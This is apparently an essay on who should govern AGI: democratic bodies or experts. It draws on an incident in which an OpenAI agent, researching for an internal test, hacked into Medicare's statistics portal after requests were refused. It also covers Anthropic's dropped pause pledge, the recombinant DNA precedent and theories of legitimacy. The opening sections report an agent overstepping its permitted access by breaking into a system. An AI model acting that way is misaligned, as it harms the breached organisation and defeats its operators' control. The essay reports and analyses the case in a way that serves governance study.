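Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. It failed to get unpublished data from one health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read internal files and aggregate statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

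Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of messages that the government released in parliament on 23 November. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese first said the breach happened on 18 July, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), but according to the documents, it happened in June.

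| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it (by 12 August) | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email (10 September) | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the agency's staff seeing it | About 36 hours |
| From the email to closing the portal | 5 days |
| From the email to telling the prime minister's office | 9 days |
| From the email to the public announcement (24 September) | 14 days |

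OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, which partly excuses the first delay. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the second to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI then reported the breach to a mailbox for cybersecurity tips from the public.

Pausing a dangerous training run protects a company, but telling a government about a break-in exposes it to investigation, and Australia is now considering whether OpenAI committed a crime. This difference in incentives may explain why OpenAI stopped work within days but took a month to write to the victim. Medicare was one of many cases. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

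The government did poorly too. Its security agencies had not detected the intrusion, and Services Australia, which runs Medicare, rated the incident "low" in impact. The country's AI Safety Institute heard about it only after a minister's adviser asked by text message whether anyone had told it. The agency's head of information security also planned to seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing without mutual consent, which would have let two organisations decide when the public found out. Still, the government announced the incident 14 days after the email, which OpenAI had taken 83 days to send.

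The political response will take longer. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, so even this well-publicised breach will not lead to a law until at least six months after it happened.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

A company's ability to act quickly also makes its promises easier to withdraw. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was a voluntary plan for handling catastrophic risks. The policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic removed that pledge on 24 February 2026 without needing a regulator's permission.

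Anthropic (2026) complained that government action on AI safety "has moved slowly". It had hoped that its thresholds for dangerous capabilities would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the tests were often too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed one. Some of the strongest safeguards would also be very hard for one company to put in place without government help.

So the slowness of legislatures helped remove a safeguard, which supports the complaint that democratic control is too slow. It also shows why a public body can't leave the problem to experts until it catches up. Anthropic paused some training a few months later, although no pledge required it. Its staff may well do so again, but the public has no way to make them.

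### Does a race rule out public control?

Anthropic also defended the change with an argument about rivals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

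This argument applies to any restraint that slows development, whoever imposes it. An expert agency that demands six months of testing delays a developer as much as a parliament that does so. Democracies can also choose to go faster, as the United States did when Congress paid for the Apollo programme. The race counts against democratic control in particular only if voters would be more cautious than experts, or if deliberation takes time. A legislature can avoid much of the delay from deliberation by agreeing on the rule before anyone needs it.

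Suppose two developers can each pause or continue, and each would most like both to pause but fears pausing alone. Each will pause if it can be sure that the other is pausing too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and the missing remedy is a way for each developer to check what the other is doing. Anthropic seems to see its position this way, since it has promised to follow its recommendations for the whole industry if it can be confident that the relevant rivals are doing the same.

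If instead each developer would rather continue whether or not the other pauses, even though both would be better off if both paused, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Checking that both have paused is then not enough, and somebody also has to penalise a company that continues.

A developer's own experts can't provide either remedy alone. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, which the company can manage by itself, from pacing across the field, which "requires coordination between government and industry". Governments also help create the race. They subsidise research, buy AI systems, approve data centres and decide which chips companies may export, all of which affects how hard developers push. Zimmermann therefore wants journalists and activists to make officials question the idea of an arms race rather than assume that Europe must copy OpenAI or Google to catch up.

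The race argument is stronger between countries, because no legislature has authority over both sides and treaties take years. If a reckless foreign rival were a few months behind, a long national pause could be a serious mistake. That would depend on how close the rival is and how dangerous the technology is, and a government could assess both with expert advice. Even if a pause would be a mistake, that would be a reason to have a government that can act quickly, and would not show that a company's researchers should decide.

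### Powers ready in advance

Legislatures can make up for some of their slowness by giving agencies emergency powers in advance. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft three days later, using power Congress had delegated long before. China's regulator had acted two days earlier, so having the power doesn't guarantee using it promptly, but Congress didn't cause that delay. The EU's AI Office already has some comparable powers over general-purpose AI models.

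An agency can't use such powers on an incident it hasn't heard about, so it also needs companies to report quickly. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Medicare breach hurt nobody and probably would not have counted as a critical safety incident, which suggests that the definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline.

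Whether companies need permission to proceed matters even more. A slow legislature has little control if companies may proceed until somebody stops them, but if they need permission first, slow deliberation delays the product and the public keeps control. Voters who know what they give up by waiting may still prefer to wait, in which case the policy is working as they intended.

A slower process also gives the losing side time to object. In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers argues against AI tools that steer people towards consensus, because democracy is supposed to keep disagreements open so that people can challenge and revise decisions. If nobody can revise a decision about AGI later, people have to object before it is made, which is a reason to allow more time.

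### Is oversight impotent at any speed?

Scott Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, thinks faster institutions would make no difference. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) calls it "simply delusional" to expect today's democracies to keep AI in check. He argues that capitalist democracies protect private property from voters, so elections have never given people much control over economic power, and the companies building AI have a great deal of that power.

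The technology makes matters worse because law works by threatening people and companies with sanctions, while an autonomous AI agent isn't a legal person, can't go to prison and can move across borders. Veitch concludes that its conduct is neither legal nor illegal, a condition he calls "a-legality". He expects authoritarian states to fail to control AI agents too, since these states govern through fear and loyalty, and an AI agent feels neither.

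The Medicare agent fits part of this description. It continued after the portal refused its requests, and no court can punish it. But courts can punish OpenAI, which built the agent and ran it on computers the company controls. Veitch's argument applies best to agents that no longer depend on any company, and he gives little evidence that such agents already operate on a large scale.

Veitch also anticipates the objection that law can improve, as English law did when it stopped allowing husbands to rape their wives. He answers that a similar change for AI would mean giving up property rights and other foundations of a capitalist economy. That seems too strong, because regulators already keep medicines and aircraft off the market in countries that have private property. And if Veitch is right, his argument still doesn't support technocratic control, because he expects AI to escape its creators'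 control too.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1977

Scientists and a city council each controlled gene splicing at different times. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. Some of them feared that a gut bacterium carrying tumour virus genes might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer.

1. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments. The voluntary pause lasted about seven months.
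2. In February 1975, around 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. In three and a half days they decided that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait.
3. The US National Institutes of Health took another 16 months to turn this into guidelines for the research it funded. It published them in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment from P1 to P4.
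4. Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council held public hearings and, in July 1976, voted for a three-month moratorium on work at P3 and above, which it later extended by another three months.
5. The city appointed a review board of residents who did not work in the field, including a nurse who was also a nun, a structural engineer and a former mayor. They studied the dispute for nearly four months. In January 1977 they recommended allowing P3 research with safeguards beyond the national guidelines, such as monitoring the health of laboratory workers.
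6. In February 1977 the council turned the recommendations into a local law, which also banned P4 experiments. Seven months had passed since the moratorium began.

The scientists took almost two years to get from Berg's letter to national guidelines, and the city took seven months to get from a moratorium to a law. The city had the easier task because it could start from the guidelines, but lay people did not hold up the science for long, and they did not ban it, as some researchers had feared they would. In the early 1980s the biotechnology company Biogen opened laboratories in Cambridge, which later became one of the industry's main centres.

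The two groups also decided different questions. The scientists at Asilomar worked out how to do the experiments safely. The meeting's organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The Cambridge board asked whether residents should accept the remaining risk, and concluded that scientists had no right to decide that by themselves.

Both pauses worked because the research stopped while people were deciding. That was easier to arrange in 1976 than it would be for AGI. Much of the work happened at universities that depended on public grants, so the National Institutes of Health could attach conditions to the money. Frontier developers have private investors and commercial rivals. AI also moves faster. A seven-month wait delayed a few laboratories then, but in seven months of 2026 OpenAI went from its first model with "High" hacking ability to its first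 at the "Critical" level, the top of its scale.

Biologists could also learn from small experiments. They worked with weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and as evidence accumulated, the danger proved much smaller than many had feared. Developers can test AI models before release too, but a model may behave differently outside the test, and by then a mistake may be irreversible.

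Asilomar did not stop a determined rival, either. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was building a secret biological weapons programme that would use the same techniques. Cambridge could at least control what happened within its own boundaries, because an inspector can visit a P3 laboratory. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, by contrast, was working for a company in San Francisco, and no Australian official knew it was running.

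## Who has the right to decide?

Even if OpenAI had caught its agent within a minute of the break-in at Medicare, Australians could still have asked what gave a company in San Francisco the right to run that agent at all. Skill and speed improve decisions, but they don't by themselves give a decision-maker legitimacy, which justifies holding people to decisions they disagree with.

### By the people and for the people

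The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf developed the distinction between input and output legitimacy and used it to ask whether the European Union could be democratic. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), he linked input legitimacy, which rests on who takes part, to Abraham Lincoln's government "by the people", and output legitimacy, which rests on results, to government "for the people". For Scharpf, the results that count are solutions to shared problems that people could not solve separately.

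Supporters of democratic governance mostly justify authority by how decisions are made. In their view, a parliament's ban on a model binds even the people who opposed it, because they had the same chance as everyone else to influence the decision. Technocrats mostly look at results, and hold that an agency of scientists may bind people who never chose it because its decisions keep those people safer and make them better off.

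AGI poses problems for both technocratic and democratic claims to authority. A food safety agency can point to decades of results, but nobody has a record of managing AGI, so experts who want to govern it can't yet justify their authority by results. They also need someone to decide which results count as good. Democrats face a different problem, because a vote can authorise something terrible. If a referendum approved an AGI release that killed thousands of people in a neighbouring country, a high turnout would not make the release rightful.

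Scharpf also thought that majority rule requires the losing side to see the winners as part of the same community and trust them not to abuse their victory. He doubted that Europeans had enough of this common identity, and thought the EU had to depend more on results, which requires only that people share some interests. The same doubt applies even more to a worldwide vote.

### Being right and being in charge

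In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund agrees with technocrats that some political decisions are better than others, whatever the voters think, and that some people know better than the rest. But he asks the experts "who made you boss?", and argues that knowing better does not by itself give them the right to be obeyed. He calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy.

To have the right to decide, an expert would need a justification that people with any reasonable point of view could accept. Estlund thinks any method of picking out the wise will fail this test. Suppose a government gives control of AGI to the engineers who have best predicted how models behave. Many of those engineers are also well paid and own shares in AI companies, which might bias them enough to cancel out the benefit of their skill. A citizen can reasonably suspect this without being able to prove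 it. Estlund made the same objection to giving educated people extra votes.

Estlund argues that democratic decisions have authority partly because they tend to be better than random ones. Fairness alone isn't enough, since tossing a coin would also be fair. If the public were reliably wrong about AGI, as it would be in Condorcet's model when each voter is right less than half the time, his defence of democracy would weaken, but the engineers still wouldn't gain the right to rule by default.

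One of Estlund's examples does help the technocrat. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells an uninjured passenger to help with the wounded. The passenger never agreed to take orders, but it would be wrong to refuse, and Estlund argues that a wrongful refusal doesn't cancel the attendant's authority. A safety team that orders everyone at a company to shut down a runaway agent is in a similar position. But the attendant's authority lasts only as long as the emergency and covers only what the emergency requires, so authority of this kind would not extend to years of decisions about what to build.

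### What a central bank may do

Technocrats can best defend their right to decide by saying that the legislature gave it to them for a particular job and can withdraw it. Central banks are the usual model. The Bank of England sets interest rates, but the elected government sets the inflation target, currently 2%. If inflation strays more than one percentage point from the target, the Bank's governor must write an open letter explaining why. The Treasury can take back control of interest rates in extreme circumstances.

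Politicians have a good reason to limit their own power like this. A government facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates and leave its successor to deal with the inflation. It might be just as tempted to approve a risky model from a national champion, so an independent AI agency could serve voters' interests better than the politicians they elected.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out conditions for this kind of delegation in *Unelected Power* (2018). Roughly, the legislature must be able to state a goal and check progress towards it, the public's preferences must be settled, and the experts must have tools they can expect to work. The agency must not have to make big choices about who gains and loses, society's values, or who holds political power.

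Testing whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent nearly meets these conditions, because almost everyone wants the same result and chemists know what to look for. The decision to build AGI meets hardly any of them. People disagree about whether they want it, nobody knows whether the safety methods will work, and AGI could shift wealth and political power far more than a change in interest rates does.

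Even an agency with the narrower job would be harder to supervise than a central bank. When British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, everyone could see that the Bank of England had missed its target. A legislature might tell an AI agency to keep the risk of catastrophe below one in 10,000 a year. If the true risk were one in 100, there would still be a 90% chance of no catastrophe in ten years, and the agency would look successful. The legislature would have to judge it by other evidence, such as near misses and whether outside testers can reproduce its results.

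The companies can't claim delegated authority either, because no legislature has delegated the decision about AGI to them. They may build AI because the law doesn't forbid it. The legal scholar Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that frontier developers are engaged in a form of public rule-making without public authorisation, however well their models perform. They write the rules for what their models will and won't do, and those rules affect what people around the world can say and find out. This is a reason to reject the argument a technocrat could make that AI companies, like bakeries, don't need a mandate.

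### A decision before the guardrails

Most proposals for controlling AGI assume that someone will build it. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, think the public must first decide whether anyone should. *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024) defines AGI as a non-biological system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person, and argues that such a system could change economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention. The people are sovereign in a democracy, so such a large decision belongs to them, but a few people at a few companies are making it.

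Some of those companies have unusual structures meant to serve the public interest, but Lazar and Pascal reply that a board of directors can't represent everyone whose life AGI would change. They accept that safety rules are necessary, but those rules only cover how to build AGI. They want the public or its representatives to decide explicitly whether to build it.

In a free society, people don't usually need permission to invent things, and if a legislature dislikes what they are doing, it can pass a law. Nobody voted on the printing press or the internet, as a defender of the companies could point out. Allowing inventions by default is sensible when their effects arrive gradually and people can correct the mistakes. But democracies already require prior approval for nuclear power stations and new medicines, because these may do harm before a legislature can act. AGI has more in common with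 them, at least if its developers are right about what it could do.

Lazar and Pascal use human cloning to show that societies can slow or stop a technology if they choose to. The comparison doesn't fully support their point, because cloning a person offered little profit and no military advantage, so a country that banned it gave up almost nothing. AGI promises both profit and military advantage, so a ban would face much stronger resistance.

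It is also hard to say when the decision would take place. The same training methods may lead to both chatbots and AGI, so companies don't switch from making one to making the other on a particular day. A legislature could address this by requiring its approval before anyone trains a system above a stated level of capability, though it would then have to choose the level, probably with expert help. It could also vote more than once, because the public might approve of AGI as a distant possibility but feel differently when the first test results arrived.

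Lazar and Pascal also worry about an AGI that is safe and under human control. If it were better than most people at cognitive tasks, it would probably be better at governing too. Clubs, schools and government agencies would then have reasons to hand over one task after another, until the AGI was choosing society's priorities as well as carrying them out. Estlund's objection applies here too, because knowing better than everyone does not entitle a machine to give orders, though people might forget this after years of good advice.

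### Giving advice and having control

If voters do approve of AGI, a company might invite the public to help decide how the system should behave. Lazar and Pascal welcome such exercises and say they have already improved some systems, but they distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. A company that asks for inputs chooses the questions, so it can ask people how politely its model should refuse a request without asking whether it should train the next model.

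They expect the interests of the public and of investors to conflict often, for example over which data to use for training. They argue that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, those investors will set its agenda, whatever its legal structure. Their example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman. Within a week, after pressure from staff and investors, he was back and most of the board was leaving. One episode doesn't prove the rule, but it does show that a formal power may be of little use when exercising it could destroy the company.

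Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, measure participation with a ladder that the policy writer Sherry Arnstein devised in 1969. On the bottom rungs, officials merely educate or manipulate citizens. On the middle rungs, they consult citizens but can ignore the answers, which Arnstein considered tokenism. Citizens have power only near the top, where they share the final decision or make it themselves. Maas and Moreno Inglés think real control over AI would have to include the option of refusing a system altogether, which people invited to help design one seldom have.

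Meta's Oversight Board works rather like a court. It hears appeals about posts that Meta has removed or left up, and publishes its reasons. Abiri grants that procedures like this can make decisions less arbitrary, but says they justify only how Meta uses its power over public speech, not its right to hold that power.

Lazar and Pascal propose close public oversight and a "public option", a well-funded public developer alongside the private ones. In *Democratizing AI*, Zimmermann (2026) also favours public ownership, along with civic participation and institutional reform, to help the public take back the power to set the agenda. A public developer would at least answer to elected politicians, but it might add another competitor to the race, and politicians can also neglect the public interest.

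### If the public chose no better

A technocrat might ask why it matters who decides if everyone ends up healthier and richer. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, try to answer without claiming that participation improves results. Many advocates of democratising AI do claim this, arguing that a system will work better if its makers listen to the people it affects. Anyone who relies on that argument alone has to abandon it if experts do better by themselves.

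Their own argument, taken from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, concerns the relationship between the people who decide and the people who live with the decision. For Young, people suffer domination when others can set the conditions of their lives and they have no such power in return. For example, a company whose AGI runs hospitals, schools and banks might run them generously. Patients would get excellent care, but they would depend on the company's goodwill and could do nothing if its next chief executive were less generous. On Young's account, this dependence is unjust even while the company treats them well.

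Wielinga and Buijsman see milder versions of the same problem today. Most people can hardly avoid search engines and social media, whose algorithms influence what they learn and whom they talk to. In Dutch municipalities, civil servants have developed algorithms without a policy decision by elected politicians. Wielinga and Buijsman say that if an elected government had ordered these systems, the systems would not dominate citizens, although they could still oppress a group whose views nobody had heard. So people need a voice, and decision-makers have to give it real weight.

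Wielinga and Buijsman also cite experiments on whether people value having a say for its own sake. In a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues, groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. People did not think the algorithm was fairer after an explanation of how it worked, but they did after a chance to try out and discuss other divisions, even though 80% of the groups kept the original one. Wielinga and Buijsman think this suggests that people value being heard, but they acknowledge that the participants may simply have satisfied themselves that no other division was better. Either way, the study measured whether people accept a procedure, which is legitimacy in Weber's descriptive sense, so the case for a right to decide has to rest on the argument about domination alone.

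The argument from domination works fairly well for AGI. Wielinga and Buijsman don't specify how much influence over people's lives amounts to domination, which makes the argument harder to apply to less powerful technologies, since even supermarkets influence people's lives. But an AGI that could do most human work would pass any plausible threshold.

The non-domination argument has less force against expert agencies. If voters can replace the legislature, and the legislature can overrule the agency, people have some power over the agency, so non-domination rules out control by companies but allows delegation. The argument also can't outweigh every difference in results. Wielinga and Buijsman say that a just procedure can sometimes take priority over the best outcome, but if public control doubled the chance of human extinction, equal standing would do little to make up for it.

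### Himmelreich's five objections

Himmelreich (2022), a philosopher who believes in democracy, is the best-known critic of this literature. *Against “Democratizing AI”* opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Rather than add new layers of participation, he would keep existing democratic institutions and make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

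Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) took up the wider dispute in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They describe eight "traps", sceptical arguments that look plausible at first but are misconceptions. They accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, and object only to rejecting it too early and for bad reasons. Readers can apply their warning to Himmelreich by asking whether each of his objections counts against public control of AGI or only against one way of organising it.

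Himmelreich first argues that AI does not need democratic legitimation of its own. As Maas and Moreno Inglés explain his argument, participation needs a justification because it is expensive, slow and sometimes bad for the quality of decisions. That justification could come from coercion, a pervasive impact on people's lives, or people's involvement in a system of cooperation, but Himmelreich finds that AI adds none of these. For example, a court that uses software to help sentence people was coercing them before it bought the software, and as a public institution it already needs legitimacy.

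Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because nobody in a modern society can opt out of it. That stretches the word, since nobody can easily opt out of electricity either. Their reply about impact is better. They argue that one can't separate a system from the society that uses it, because its design favors particular values, such as one definition of fairness over another. Wielinga and Buijsman add that search engines and social networks could not exist without their algorithms, so no older institution had the same impact before them. AGI would be an even clearer case, because a company that sets out to build a replacement for most human work is creating a new source of power. Himmelreich was writing in early 2022, before ChatGPT, about tools that institutions adopt.

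He has a stronger case when he argues that participation is redundant because it overlaps with existing structures of governance. A new assembly for AI might duplicate the work of parliaments, courts and regulators, or make it less clear who is responsible for it. But existing institutions may not oversee a particular decision, as the Dutch municipalities show. No public body in the United States had to approve the training of the model that broke into Medicare's portal. A legislature could fill this gap by giving a regulator more power, which is the kind of reform Himmelreich prefers.

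Participation also takes time, money and connections, and he argues that this leads to injustice, because the people with the least of these are often the ones an AI system harms most. A consultation may then give more influence to people who were already comfortable. Wielinga and Buijsman take this seriously, and add that organisers can exploit the people who do attend by using their unpaid advice to make a product more profitable. They suggest paying participants and finding other ways to represent people who are too ill or busy to attend. Maas and Moreno Inglés would involve representative groups rather than everybody. These remedies deal with most of the objection. Elections have the same inequality, since richer people vote more, but few people see that as a reason to stop holding them.

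Himmelreich also calls participation morally myopic, meaning that it produces popular oversights and moral problems of its own. For example, people invited to discuss a chatbot may talk about the answers that offended them and forget the absent workers who labelled its training data. But experts have blind spots too. Lin, in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, mentions an algorithm, widely used in American hospitals, that gave Black patients fewer medical resources. Its designers had used past spending on a patient as a measure of need, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Zimmermann claims that democratic decisions are highly imperfect but that control by corporate boards and technical elites is worse. She does little to show this, but she is right that a fault in public judgement supports technocracy only if experts do better.

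Himmelreich's last objection is that participation is the wrong response to injustice, in theory and in practice. A majority can vote to oppress a minority, and Wielinga and Buijsman's point about oppressive systems ordered by elected governments supports the objection. Lin replies that this critique covers only direct and broad participation in governance, and that other forms of democratisation may do more about injustice. Lin also warns of "democracy washing", in which the label "democratising AI" shields a practice from scrutiny, so Lin and Himmelreich agree on a good deal. For AGI, the objection largely fails to address the argument from legitimacy, which is that people have a right to decide. They can have that right even if they decide unjustly, just as adults have a right to manage their own money even if they manage it badly.

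Together, the objections seriously weaken the idea that more participation is always better. They offer little support for technocracy, because Himmelreich's alternative is a more democratic state. They also leave unsolved the problem that AI is for sale nearly everywhere, which reforming any one state can't fix.

### Which public?

The Swedish political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal treat AI governance as a global matter. They criticise calling governance good whenever it avoids bad outcomes, because this ignores how people reached the decision. They argue that legitimacy requires at least a minimum of democracy, which much of today's global AI governance lacks. Wielinga and Buijsman note that Erman and Furendal intend this claim to fit a range of theories of legitimacy, and therefore say more about how to make AI governance democratic than about why. But even a minimum of democracy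 needs an electorate, and people don't agree on who belongs to a global one.

The problem is harder under the principle of non-domination. If a company dominates Americans by making decisions about AGI without answering to them, then an American majority that doesn't answer to Kenyans dominates Kenyans in the same way. About 155 million people voted in the 2024 US presidential election, and a bare majority of them would be about 1% of the world's population.

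France's nuclear tests are a real case of this kind. From 1966 to 1974, elected French governments tested nuclear weapons in the open air in Polynesia, and fallout drifted across the Pacific. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973. While it considered the case, the court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries' territory. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and tested again that summer. In 1974, after years of protest, France announced that its open-air tests would end that year, and the court then found that there was nothing left to decide. The French government was legitimate, but it is hard to see how French votes gave it any right to expose New Zealanders to radiation.

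| Who decides | Main advantage | Who has no say | Power to enforce the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national majority | It already has a parliament, courts and regulators | Most of the world, and future people | Strong, but mainly within its borders |
| All affected people | Every living person exposed to the risk has a vote | Future people | None, since no such electorate exists |
| An international body | Its rules can cover developers in many countries | People whose governments don't represent them, and future people unless someone speaks for them | Only as much as states allow |

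If everyone affected by AGI were given a vote, who could vote would depend on what the voters decided. A translator in Peru may lose her work to AGI if they permit it, but not if they ban it. The philosopher Robert Goodin concluded that the vote would have to go to everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for AGI means everyone. The world has no electoral roll, and many governments would not allow a free vote. A billion people might also be outvoted on whether to risk their lives, and accepting the result would take a degree of trust that Scharpf doubted even Europeans had in one another.

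Future people can't vote under any system, though they may have the most at stake. Even a fair vote among the living could be biased towards haste, because seriously ill people have reason to dislike delay, while someone born in 2100 gains little from speed and loses everything if AGI goes wrong. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who reviews the work of public bodies and makes recommendations but can't overrule them. A guardian with a veto over AGI would protect future people better, but would also have to answer Estlund's question, because future people can neither appoint nor dismiss the guardian.

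An international body at least has precedents. But it would be only weakly democratic, because governments send the delegates and some governments don't answer to voters. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Weighting votes by population would correct that but also give large autocracies more power. The body would therefore have to justify itself mainly by its results, as Scharpf thought the EU did. That would be easier if its job were narrow, such as preventing releases that could cause mass deaths anywhere, than if it also decided which values AI should follow.

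The three options can be combined, because permitting AGI and forbidding it affect outsiders differently. A country that lets its companies build AGI may endanger foreigners, while one that forbids it mostly withholds a benefit from them. A national majority therefore has a much stronger claim to forbid AGI development at home than to accept its risks on everyone's behalf. An international body could limit the risk that any country may impose on others, leaving each legislature free to be stricter.

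A supporter of the arms-race argument would object that refusal also affects outsiders if it lets a reckless rival take the lead. That risk is a reason to seek an agreement that includes the rival. It doesn't give the more careful country a right to risk other people's lives, though it may leave that country with no option that everyone could accept. Requiring unanimous consent would not help, because any government could then block the technology forever or sell its consent.

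## Do technical and philosophical writings on AGI favour different governance?

Most defenders of the public's right to decide about AGI are philosophers and political theorists, but the philosopher Jason Brennan would give informed voters more power than ignorant ones. Judging which way a whole field leans requires a wider sample of its members' writing than the work of a few well-known names.

The sociologist Ross Graham seems to be the only person to have compared the fields directly. His *Discourse analysis of academic debate of ethics for AGI* (online 2021, print 2022) concludes that technical writers favour technocratic governance of AGI, while writers from philosophy and neighbouring fields favour democratic governance. Many of his quotations contain less about governance than this conclusion suggests, and the two groups of writers overlap.

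### How Graham compared the two literatures

Graham wanted to know what researchers in technical and philosophical fields would find if they looked up the ethics of AGI, a term he uses for any AI at least as intelligent as people. In 2019 he searched Engineering Village, a database of more than 20 million articles, to represent what he calls "technicians", in fields such as computer science, electrical engineering and physics. He also searched PhilPapers, a philosophy archive, to represent "philosophy-adjacent disciplines", which include theology and anthropology.

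1. He started from each database's own categories for the ethics or philosophy of AI, and checked in May 2019 that these captured everything an ordinary search would find.
2. Within them he looked for works on ethics that also matched "artificial general intelligence", "AGI", "superintelligence" or "high-level machine intelligence".
3. He removed duplicates, reprints, unpublished work and three irrelevant articles. That left 81 articles and books: 38 from the technical database, 39 from the philosophical one and 4 from both.
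4. He tagged each work with its database, then labelled the passages that dealt with ethics.
5. He went over the labels several times and merged them into broader debates. Labels about scientists, legislators, bad actors and public opinion, for example, became one debate about democratic and technocratic governance.

A work counted as containing a theme if at least one paragraph argued for it, so a long book with one paragraph favouring expert control counted as much as an article devoted to the subject.

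Graham then wrote up the seven debates he considered most significant, whether for their ethical importance, the amount written about them, or the especially sharp contrast between the groups. Choosing some debates for their contrast makes the two literatures look further apart than they are overall.

He had also predicted the result on governance. He expected technical writers to want less public input because they are closer to the profits from new technology and because AGI was already attracting public criticism. He expected philosophers to be more democratic because a survey had found them generally egalitarian in politics.

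### Who should have authority?

According to Graham, the technical case against public control starts with voters' lack of knowledge. AGI raises hard ethical questions, and people have no real examples to learn from. The public has also resisted new machines before, as when the Luddites smashed textile machinery in the 1810s.

The technical writers worry more about politicians than about voters. They argue that elected officials know little about technology and think about the next election, so a frightened public may push them into short-sighted rules. These writers would therefore keep authority at the top but move it from politicians to technical experts. Alan Singer makes the boldest claim, that scientists and technologists have a "distinctive-competence" in ethical work of this kind.

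Graham says that technical writers do not oppose democracy in general, but fear that too much attention to lay people's worries about AGI will produce bad policy. Some of their proposals would also spread influence more widely. Seth Baum and colleagues prefer modest grants for many research groups to a single crash programme like the Manhattan Project. Other writers want help from sociologists, psychologists and artists. Montes and Goertzel even propose a mainly democratic system with limited expert "stewardship".

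This position may be less technocratic than Graham's label suggests. Someone who distrusts politicians' short-term incentives could accept delegation to an agency like a central bank, as many democrats would. Graham's categories don't separate a preference for delegation from a preference for experts whom nobody can overrule, so his result doesn't measure how many technical writers hold each view.

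Writers on the philosophical side doubted that the people who build AGI would use power better than anyone else. Miles Brundage pointed out that past technologies have not benefited everyone equally. Nick Bostrom described an AGI that its makers control well but use to serve only a small group. In that case, the engineers' skill makes things worse for everyone outside the group.

These writers also questioned whether anyone is an expert on AGI. Armstrong and colleagues had argued that predictions about a machine nobody has built are rarely tested. Torres suggested that a superintelligence could end human science by working out a complete theory of everything on its own, and Graham asks whether any human could then claim to be an AGI expert. Graham concludes that the philosophy-side writers preferred slower, participatory deliberation.

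Technical and philosophical writers both treated the risk of human extinction as the main ethical problem and thought that people alive now have strong duties to future generations. They wanted a very cautious approach, with more research and more involvement from universities, governments and companies, and they admitted that existing expertise was far from sufficient. So their dispute over who should decide can't come simply from one side thinking AGI dangerous and the other thinking it safe.

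### What the quotations support

Graham's discussion of governance quotes ten technical works and five philosophy-side ones. Many of the quotations concern something other than who should have authority.

The remark about needing examples comes from a paper by Ben Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj on how AGI systems might develop ethically. The "intelligent agent" in that remark seems to be the machine, but Graham applies the point to the public. Another quotation is a warning about "shortsighted decisions of upper management", which seems to describe a company more than a parliament. A third is the claim that cautious, patient measures are alien to human nature, which would apply to engineers as well. Only Singer, and Montes and Goertzel, clearly propose a larger role for experts in governing.

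The quotations from the philosophical writings have a similar weakness. They give reasons to distrust experts, but none recommends giving the public a say, and a writer can distrust both experts and voters. Torres's chapter argues for a world government run by a friendly superintelligence, which is far from public control.

Graham read all 81 works but had room to quote only a few, so the works he doesn't quote may support him better. But the quotations are stronger evidence that the two literatures emphasise different dangers than that they recommend different institutions. The technical works focus on fearful voters and ignorant politicians, while the philosophical works focus on powerful builders and false expertise.

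### Do the databases separate engineers from philosophers?

Graham sorted works by the database he found them in, not by their authors' training. He acknowledges that each database includes some writers from other fields, but considers their number modest. The backgrounds of the people he quotes suggest that it was larger.

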